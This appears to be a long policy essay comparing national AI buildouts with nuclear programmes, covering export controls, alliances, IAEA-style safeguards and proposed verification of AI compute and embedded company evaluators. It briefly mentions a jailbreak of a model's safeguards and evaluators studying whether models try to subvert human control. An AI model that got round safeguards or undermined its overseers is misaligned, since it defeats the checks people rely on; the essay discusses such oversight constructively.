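American officials tend to describe Chinese AI as a military and strategic threat. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it said that China was using such technology to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe its plans to use AI throughout its operations.

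Chinese officials have complained more about what American policy denies China than about what American models might do. The foreign ministry responded to the 2022 restrictions by accusing the United States of abusing export controls to protect its technological lead. State media dismiss much American talk of danger as salesmanship, and according to Mazarr, most Chinese experts expect a gradual competition. Chinese military planners may be more worried in private, but the public statements suggest that the United States fears what China would do with advanced AI, while China fears that the United States will keep it from catching up.

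Both governments can find support for their fears in the same facts. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Depending on how much they trust China, Americans could see this as a second route to dominance or as companies making do with too few chips. Chinese officials can likewise read American export controls as defensive or as an attempt to keep China poor and weak.

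Form of government could also affect how the United States responds if its lead shrinks. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, found that declining authoritarian powers had usually preferred preventive war against a rising challenger, but that no democracy had ever started one. Democracies had accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on the challenger's form of government. This is somewhat reassuring about a full-scale American war against China, but much less so about limited attacks, since democracies bombed nuclear sites in 1981 (Israel) and 2025 (Israel and the United States).

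### Britain, Japan and the Gulf

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that shows how American officials ranked other countries' buildouts. It would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply with its main provisions.

| Country | Government | Relation to the United States | Treatment under the rule |
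|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Japan | Democracy | Ally | No national limit |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Monarchy | Partner | National limit |
| China | One-party state | Rival | Barred from buying |

The ranking fits both enmity and regime type, so it cannot show which mattered more. Later events suggest that enmity did. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would draw about five times as much power as SpaceX's Colossus 2. Washington was supporting a very large buildout in an autocracy. Even many American critics of such deals objected largely because they feared that the chips would end up in China, a rival.

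Japan's position is a reason to doubt that race alone determines who alarms Washington. But these countries also differ from China in size, and much of their new capacity depends on American chips and companies. A British or Emirati programme that could overtake the American one might be less welcome in Washington.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A survey experiment that varied the country behind an AI programme could separate these explanations, but none appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In the closest work, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about military uses of AI. They expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of these uses, but found that such people were more supportive. One possible explanation, which the survey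 did not test directly, is that people who think AI is dangerous do not want only other countries' armies to have it.

*conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to the nuclear experiments. In its scenario, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and China will soon hand it control of military systems. China is hiding its position, and no more reliable intelligence will arrive in time. Advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike, and the question is whether to authorise it. Strong support for a strike could therefore reflect fear of China, the secrecy, the deadline or the advisers' unanimity.

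A better test would describe a large data centre with an unclear purpose and vary only the owner. The owner might be a democracy or an autocracy, and might have fought the respondent's country or never fought it, with a separate group of respondents for each of the four combinations. Respondents would first estimate the chance that the owner meant to use AI to coerce other countries, then say what their government should do. Asking both questions would show whether enmity changes what people think the data centre is for or only how much they fear its owner. If the effects were as large as the 11 points for democracy in the nuclear experiment, about 300 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between two groups.

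### Old enemies and sudden alarm

Even a perfect measure of enmity would be of little help in predicting when alarm will rise. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites. Their relations have changed a great deal since then, but they have been rivals throughout the current AI buildout. American alarm still jumped in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Americans had changed their estimate of how far China lagged behind, but relations had not suddenly worsened that month.

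Sobek, Foster and Robison found a similar pattern in the nuclear record, where the risk of military conflict was linked to how close a state had come to acquiring a bomb. They argue that a programme gives rivals both a reason and an opportunity to settle their grievances by force before it is complete. Enmity determines which programmes rivals watch, and progress in those programmes then alarms them. An AI buildout has no agreed point of completion, so rivals could see almost any impressive new model as their last chance to act.

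Friendly relations can also mislead an observer. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, then seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites during the border crisis of 1969. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for civilian use, and India used it for its first nuclear test in 1974. Fuhrmann reports that countries that receive peaceful nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, especially if they later face an international crisis. Suppliers who judged these programmes by how friendly the recipient was at the time could easily have missed that risk.

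A friendly country's AI buildout carries some of the same risk. Its government could use advanced AI against a third country or its own citizens without being hostile to the observer, and a careless laboratory there could let a dangerous model be stolen. If the friendship ended, the data centres would remain. Their chips would need replacing within several years, which would give foreign suppliers some influence, but the country would keep any models it had already trained.

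## Alliance ties and dependence on an ally's AI

At the end of 2023, Japan held about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil. The IAEA counts 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so Japan had enough for about a thousand. Iran could have made nine from the 60 per cent enriched uranium it had in June 2025. But Japan's programme worries hardly anyone in Washington or Europe, and its alliance with the United States is a large part of the reason. Many American allies are now building up AI capacity, but their alliances explain much less about what they want it for.

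### How the alliance makes Japan look safe

The United States has been bound by treaty to defend Japan since 1960, and American officials have often said that this commitment includes the use of nuclear weapons. This promise, usually called the nuclear umbrella, gives Japan less reason to want a bomb. The alliance also lets the United States restrain Japan directly. Japanese reactors ran on American-supplied fuel, and Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to a new reprocessing plant at Tokai, then allowed it to open but limited how much fuel it could handle. The two countries also share enough interests that few Americans can imagine a Japanese bomb being used against them.

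The umbrella and the restraint should reassure any observer, because they make Japan less likely to build a bomb. Shared interests do not reassure China, because they only make Japan less likely to use a bomb against a friend. As vice-president, Joe Biden made use of China's unease. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) reports that he told Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help to rein in North Korea.

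It is hard to say how much of the calm comes from the alliance itself, because Japan was also restrained and open. Fuhrmann stresses its restraint, meaning that its leaders have not committed the country to building a bomb. In his research, countries that combined an enrichment or reprocessing plant with such restraint had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to arm. Whitlark and Mehta point to openness. In a study with Eleonora Mattiacci, they found that the United States was more likely to offer cooperation to latent states that did not hide their programmes, and Japan received a good deal of military and economic help after 1972.

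An alliance alone is weaker evidence that a country will hold back. Britain and France both built bombs as members of NATO, and in Whitlark and Mehta's data, alliances were among the factors that drove countries towards latency. An ally's promise of nuclear protection removes the motive for a bomb only while the protected country believes it, and Charles de Gaulle did not believe the American promise.

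### Latency as a way to press the patron

Allies can also use doubts about the nuclear umbrella to bargain. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might have to build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. That April the United States agreed to consult South Korea regularly on nuclear planning and to send a missile submarine to visit, while South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea's missile tests had also given the United States reason to make this offer, so Yoon's remark may not have been decisive.

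Fuhrmann calls this strategy "deterrence by proliferation". Spain tried it in 1973, before joining NATO, by showing Henry Kissinger a study that found Spain could build a bomb quickly. West Germany also used its latency to bargain hard. The threat works best if the ally could build a bomb soon, would stop if it got what it wanted, and has a patron that strongly opposes its having one. Japan meets the first two conditions, but President Trump has spoken in favour of Japan getting the bomb in the past, and the threat would be useless against a president who welcomed a Japanese bomb. South Korea has done only laboratory-scale work on enrichment and reprocessing. Poland, whose prime minister raised the nuclear option in March 2025, can do neither.

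This makes an ally's nuclear activity harder for a rival to interpret. When South Korean politicians talk about building a bomb, for example, a Chinese analyst may be hearing a message meant for Washington.

### Looking for an AI umbrella

Allies already have some protection against AI-enabled attacks. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause, and the United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that such an attack could count as an armed attack under their treaty. A hacking campaign run by AI would presumably qualify if it did enough damage. But governments would decide case by case, and neither promise was written with theft of models or economic pressure in mind.

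Guaranteed access to advanced models would protect allies in a different way, but events in June 2026 showed that they did not have it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order made no exception for allies, or even for Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but it considered the jailbreak it had seen minor. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

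In between, the G7 leaders met in France and discussed something closer to a nuclear umbrella. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) described a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban so that they could use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences against rivals such as China. The summit ended without a guarantee. French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress in the following weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*), but the leaders' joint statement mainly asked officials to study how advanced AI would affect finance, productivity and jobs. A month later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use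 new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even a firm promise of access to American models would differ from the nuclear umbrella in two ways. First, losing access does harm immediately. A bank that relies on an American model loses it the same evening access is cut. Japan, by contrast, has been under the umbrella for decades without the United States having to fire a weapon, and three weeks of doubt about it would do little harm if nobody attacked in the meantime. Second, and more important for anyone watching for warning signs, a country under the umbrella has little use for its own bomb, but a country with perfect access to American models would still want data centres for its companies, public services and army. Allies build them whether or not they trust that access, so a missing alliance is poor evidence that a buildout is hostile.

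### What Washington can withhold

The United States has ways to restrain its partners' AI. The think tank CNAS (2025) calls compute the country's most effective lever over AI abroad. It recommends giving partners useful AI applications so that they want less frontier compute of their own. This resembles the old American practice of selling reactor fuel to allies so that they would not need to enrich uranium. CNAS supports building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States in compute.

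Official US policy has mostly encouraged partners to buy American AI technology. In May 2025 Trump agreed to supply advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, The Cipher Brief reports. Two months later he created an export programme meant to bring partners into an American-led AI ecosystem and counter Chinese influence, according to the think tank IFP. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group whose first members included Japan and South Korea, to coordinate supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes going further, with fast approval for allied investment and joint safety research, so that democracies together dominate the whole AI supply chain. That plan might reassure the countries involved but would probably not reassure China.

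On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he argued China would take the data centres. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he singled out a planned site in Finland, a NATO ally, and said he would not let it proceed. He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, so the threat was not yet policy. But a Finnish official would have struggled to reconcile it with the previous year's export programme.

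These tools are also less precise than the one Carter used. American consent rights applied to reprocessing particular fuel, which left Japan free to generate electricity. Once chips reach an ally, their owner can run anything on them. Washington can cut off a cloud service more easily, but American companies then lose revenue and customers learn to keep a second supplier. Macron said at the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment.

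These levers also do not work on the largest programmes, because the United States and China have no patron to restrain them. The alliance sign is therefore of little use in assessing the two buildouts that alarm other countries most.

### Plans for domestic capacity

Macron combined his appeal for access with a promise to spend more on French AI in case cooperation failed, which Newsday (2026) described as an insurance policy. Earlier that month, the European Commission had announced measures to promote European AI and reduce reliance on American technology companies. They included "gigafactories", very large computing centres that would give Europe computing power it controlled. The Commission's original 2025 plan was for up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

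One such centre would be a serious capability, able to do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month even with chips no faster than an H100. But all five together, with 500,000 such chips, would have less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. Faster chips would narrow the gap, though American companies will be buying those too. By Epoch AI's estimates, all countries other than the United States and China together account for only about 18 per cent of the compute added since 2022.

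Many of these plans also replace dependence on an ally's AI with dependence on its chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. South Korea will be able to train models at home and keep running them if an American AI company cuts it off, but it will need American permission to buy the next generation of chips.

South Korea used its nuclear potential to press Washington, but Europe is in a weak position to do the same with such plans. Most of its AI capacity hasn't been built yet, so its position is closer to Poland's in nuclear technology than to Japan's. American governments also dreaded a South Korean bomb, whereas a good French model would mainly cost American companies some sales. Macron's warning about lost customers was probably a more effective threat.

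An American order that shut Europeans out gave European gigafactories their latest boost. China could still misread the gigafactories as part of an American-led effort to surround it, and the talk at the G7 of defending against China would support that view.

### Fear of the off switch

Allies generally do not talk about the American buildout as if it were aimed at them. After the June order, the European Commission objected that export controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology's potential should be available to all countries (The National, 2026). Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but called the cut-off "strictly nationalist".

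None of them asked the United States to build less. Austria even urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*), and governments do not usually offer to host a programme they consider a military threat.

They were worried about what Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) called a kill switch. How much a cutoff would cost a country depends on how much its economy relies on the models. Suppose a country owed 2 per cent of its output to American models and had no substitute. Losing them for 18 days, as in June, would cost it about 0.1 per cent of a year's output. If it owed them 20 per cent, the loss would be about 1 per cent. The reliance figures are invented, and the estimates ignore knock-on disruption, but they show why an ally could grow more worried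 each year as its reliance rises, even if its opinion of the United States never changed.

A country that fears dependence usually responds with subsidies, purchasing rules and second suppliers, while one that fears attack might launch an air strike. Observers who treat every new national AI plan as a sign of military rivalry will therefore overestimate the danger. The distinction might not hold for every ally. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark, so a Danish official could reasonably worry about military force as well as losing access to American AI.

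### Data centres on an ally's soil

Hosting American data centres would put the machines on the ally's own territory, but it exposes both the host and the United States to new risks. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes how the Gulf states are competing for this business. Some Americans also want more of it. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026), published ten days after Trump's threat, recommended global partnerships.

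A country that hosts an ally's AI data centres may become a target in that ally's wars. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) begins with the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. West Germany ran a similar risk during the Cold War when it hosted American nuclear weapons that it did not control.

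An attacker can stop a large cluster by destroying its cooling, transformers or generators. Owners can build underground or install drone defences, but Brookings doubts that these measures would reliably withstand a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones. It also notes that no agreement with the host government can guarantee a site's physical safety.

For the United States, the main risks are theft and loss of control. Spies or insiders could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or tamper with the system. A data centre abroad needs those weights on site even if it only answers users' questions, so keeping training at home does not remove the risk. Sharing a building with other tenants increases it. Lawfare warns that companies that choose a site in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur for its price alone could lose far more in stolen intellectual property than they save,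 and American regulators have no authority over who rents the space next door.

A host country's laws may let it compel a company to hand over data or change how it operates, even if the country is a close ally. If enough American capacity moved abroad, host governments could use it as leverage in a dispute, much as Washington uses chips now. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but does not expect data centres to become that concentrated. Its paper sets out questions for further research and does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. Google's philanthropic arm pays for the project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments allow data centres.

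Brookings adds that the United States might end up making new security commitments to defend its data centres abroad. It counts this as a risk, but a Gulf ruler without a treaty guarantee from Washington could see it as a good reason to host a US data centre.

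## Inspections and what stands in for them in AI

The United States can make a Gulf state accept checks on American chips as a condition of buying them. The United States and China have no such leverage over each other's data centres. No organisation does for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear plants. The IAEA sends inspectors to both sides and tells everyone what it concluded, so governments that distrust one another can rely on a third party.

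### How safeguards work

Safeguards start with a declaration in which a government describes the design of each nuclear plant and lists the amounts and locations of its nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes the yearly cycle that follows, in which the agency evaluates what it knows about the country, plans its checks, carries them out and draws a conclusion.

Much of the checking is bookkeeping. As the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes it, inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, measure what is in them, and compare the results with the operator's records and the government's declaration. The books should balance:

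material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and has 503 kg left. Seven kilograms are missing, nearly the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. This accounting is less useful at a very large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, 80 kg could disappear and be mistaken for measurement error.

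Inspectors do not need to open every container. If there are N containers and a cheat would have to empty d of them to get enough for a bomb, the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the risk of missing the theft that the inspectors will accept. For 200 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium each, d is 10, and inspectors who accept a 5 per cent risk need to check 52.

Inspectors use cameras and seals to monitor a site between visits. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container, but if the seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The U.S. Department of Energy also lists environmental sampling among the measures, in which inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant with cloths. Uranium particles on the cloths can reveal enrichment above the declared level.

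The cycle ends with a formal finding. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks and drew conclusions for 175 of 190 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The strongest conclusion is that all nuclear material in a country stayed in peaceful use. For countries that have not granted inspectors wider access, the agency's conclusion covers only the material they declared.

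If inspectors find a breach, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board reported Iran in 2006, and sanctions followed. It found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. Israel had prepared the attack long before, but it could now point to a finding by a body it did not control.

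### What a baseline adds

A duty to declare facilities makes other warning signs more informative. Fordow was damning largely because Iran was required to report it, whereas a company that keeps quiet about a data centre has broken no rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that in the nuclear system even a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, but an AI company that turned away a foreign inspector today would be behaving normally.

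Inspections can also reassure. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is

chance that inspectors clear a cheat ÷ chance that they clear an honest country

Suppose a rival thinks a country is equally likely to be cheating or honest, and believes that inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest countries. The ratio of a cheat's chance of a clean report to an honest country's is then 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.1, so a clean report cuts the odds of cheating from even to about 1 to 10. If the rival believes that inspectors catch only 20 per cent of cheats, the ratio is 0.84 and the report changes the odds very little. The report's effect depends on how good the rival believes the inspectors are, even if that belief is wrong. Doubts about inspectors may be one reason Fuhrmann found no clear effect of treaty membership on disputes.

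### Osirak

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, even though Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspectors had accounted for all of the reactor's fuel that January.

Israel was worried about what Iraq would do later, not about errors in the inspectors' counts. It feared that Iraq would put uranium in the reactor to make plutonium between visits, or would cooperate until it had what it needed and then throw the inspectors out. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who resigned after the raid, told the US Senate that the agency's checks could not be relied on to catch Iraq cheating. The agency disagreed. French technicians were also due to work at the site for years, which would have made cheating harder. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards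 system.

Later events partly supported Richter's general point. In the 1980s inspectors kept visiting the declared material at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak had stood, while Iraq secretly worked on enrichment in other buildings there. Inspectors uncovered that programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples.

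The Additional Protocol does not resolve Israel's other worry, which was what Saddam Hussein would do later, because a clean inspection report covers only what a country has done so far. The same problem would arise with AI, because an owner can put a data centre to a new use within hours.

### Why AI has no equivalent between states

The European Commission has the legal power closest to inspection. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from foreign developers and test their models. But the act covers models offered in the EU and exempts military uses, so it would not help China judge an American military project or the United States judge a Chinese one.

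Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean. Hatz also cites Jeffrey Ding, who studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China and found that sharing more complex safety technology took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing its own secrets.

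Inspectors would also need definite claims to check, such as a declaration that a store holds 160 kg of plutonium. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An AI agreement would probably have to start with simpler facts, such as how many chips a site holds.

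### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues would have inspectors confirm that the declared uses of large clusters follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres.

Chips are relatively easy to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a system for counting them by their unique identifiers would take less than a year to set up. The sampling formula also applies here. If an owner of 100,000 chips had secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Joint monitoring of everything that goes in and out of a facility's gates would take less than two years to set up. As a precedent, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk for about two decades.

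Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Power meters show that a cluster is busy, but not whether all the work is declared. Suppose a developer reports that 100,000 H100s ran for 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation when they really reached 45 per cent. The difference is about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a second training run above the EU's threshold. Inspectors would have to detect that difference from power readings, which is difficult because chips also draw power while they wait for data. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved technical problems.

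*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without requiring both sides to trust the same chip. These logs would help by providing raw evidence of how the owner used the machines, but someone would still have to judge whether that use was allowed. The method would not help find hidden clusters.

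Inspectors could then re-run parts of the work. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so an inspector can take one copy, repeat the declared steps and check that the result matches the next copy. Suppose a month's log of 10^26 FLOP is split into 30,000 equal segments and inspectors repeat 300 of them. That takes 10^24 FLOP, or 29 days on 1,000 H100s. The chips would cost around $30 million at $30,000 each. If the developer had falsified 1 per cent of the segments, the inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of the false ones.

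If the developer had falsified only 0.1 per cent, the chance of detection would fall to 26 per cent. A check that works well on large training runs could therefore miss the last step towards a military model, because adapting a finished model takes so little computing. Both sides would also need to trust the computers that do the re-running.

| Check | What it would show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
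| Chip count | Whether declared chips are present | Under a year |
| Joint monitoring of gates | Whether chips come or go | Under two years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a violation | Could start soon, but effectiveness unclear |
| Power sensors and re-running | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs research |
| Security features in chips | Most detailed record of use | Needs research, and some chips may need replacing |

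*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found the same gap between existing checks and what a treaty would need. The hardware checks best suited to a treaty mostly need more research or are speculative, and the ones companies can use today would contribute little to a treaty. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent layers of checks and found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that cheats could evade the technical layers until research and equipment progress substantially.

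*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, addresses that delay with a shutdown rule. If inspectors cannot rule out that chips are doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would work technically, but a company that had spent billions of dollars on the chips would object strongly.

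*How to Catch a GPU* considers only whether checks are technically feasible, and finds that hidden sites are the weak point. Inspectors should be able to control known data centres and track new chips, but finding existing chips outside the system becomes intractable as the computing needed for a violation falls. Seven of the eight proposals it compares include on-site inspectors, but only two include efforts to detect illegal chip trading. The cases of Osirak and Tuwaitha suggest this emphasis is a mistake, since Iraq did its secret work outside the area inspectors were checking.

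Research is even harder to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a ban on frontier research and estimates that tens of thousands of people do this work. It predicts that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement.

No check on this list would reveal intent. Inspectors also couldn't easily tell whether an army was using a general model, because a request to find flaws in a power company's software looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Inspectors would have to read users' requests and know who sent them, which neither companies nor armies are likely to allow. Baker and colleagues separate the question of whether inspectors can verify a rule from the question of whether the rule would prevent the harm that worries governments.

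### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks.

In October, Anthropic began hosting six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. This is a real improvement on its earlier terms, under which it could have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it let the review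 through without redactions.

The first big test of the new terms came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

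That reason makes sense for a company, but it is a problem for a rival government. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives information about compute and training as examples of what is too sensitive to publish, and those are among the first things a Chinese analyst would want to know. The IAEA also keeps plant details confidential, so an inspection system can work despite secrecy. But the IAEA's member governments elect most of its board and have a say in how it works, whereas China has no say in what METR does at Anthropic.

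On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

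Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI had delivered much less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

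Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. IAEA inspectors can likewise report obstacles, but the IAEA's board can act on their reports.

### Government institutes, Paris and the UN

Governments have their own testing bodies. The British AI Security Institute tests American models under voluntary agreements, so one country does examine another's AI, but the two are close allies. In 2025 its American counterpart tested models from China's DeepSeek without the company's help, because anyone could download them. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticized how governments were doing this work. Even good tests mainly show what a model can do, so a rival learns little from them about how the owner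 plans to use it.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is an attempt to connect some of these efforts. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to remain able to shut their models down, including during training.

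The Paris Call describes results in verification as urgent but creates no inspectors. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. The bigger problem for a rival country is that neither the United States nor China has signed it. A shared format for test results could still be useful later, since inspectors from different countries would need one.

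Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That could eventually lead to something like the IAEA, but nuclear inspections developed slowly. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, it opened in 1957, and the treaty under which its inspectors now visit most countries took effect only in 1970.

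### Checks that the builder arranges

A rival government has some reason to take METR's work seriously. A company that wanted only praise would not have let METR announce that most of its best evidence was missing, and unwelcome findings are easier to believe than flattering ones. But Gyges (2026), writing before the October terms in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Two days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

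These evaluators study different risks from the ones a rival fears, and better funding and stronger rights would not change that. OpenAI's assessors look mainly for models that act against their developer's wishes, while a Chinese official may worry more about a model that does what the American government wants. If that official thinks METR has a 5 per cent chance of discovering a secret military project and being free to report it, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, so even an excellent report would barely change the official's estimate of the chance that such a project exists.

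Honest evaluations may also cause alarm. METR's November report increased concern that leading companies were close to having AI that could build better AI on its own, and because the report is public, it may alarm people in Beijing too. Inspectors had a similar effect when they measured and reported how much 60 per cent enriched uranium Iran had.

Inspectors whom the rival helped to choose would be more persuasive, even if they only counted chips. They would not need to see a model's weights or any customer's data, but they would learn where the chips are, and a government that fears an air strike might refuse inspections for that reason. This objection is weak for the largest sites, which anyone can already find in satellite images, but much stronger for the hidden and dispersed sites that Mazarr recommends, which a rival would most want to inspect.

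## Commercial sale, open release and private ownership

Governments can learn a good deal about foreign AI without inspectors because the companies that build it also sell it, whereas outsiders could not buy the use of a uranium enrichment plant such as Natanz. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a programmer in California was testing it the same day. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends to the model.

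URENCO sells uranium enrichment to power companies in many countries, but its customers receive fuel and learn very little about the centrifuges. A customer who buys access to an AI model can try it on almost any task. If the model's developer also releases the weights, anyone can download and keep the model.

### Buying access and reading the documents

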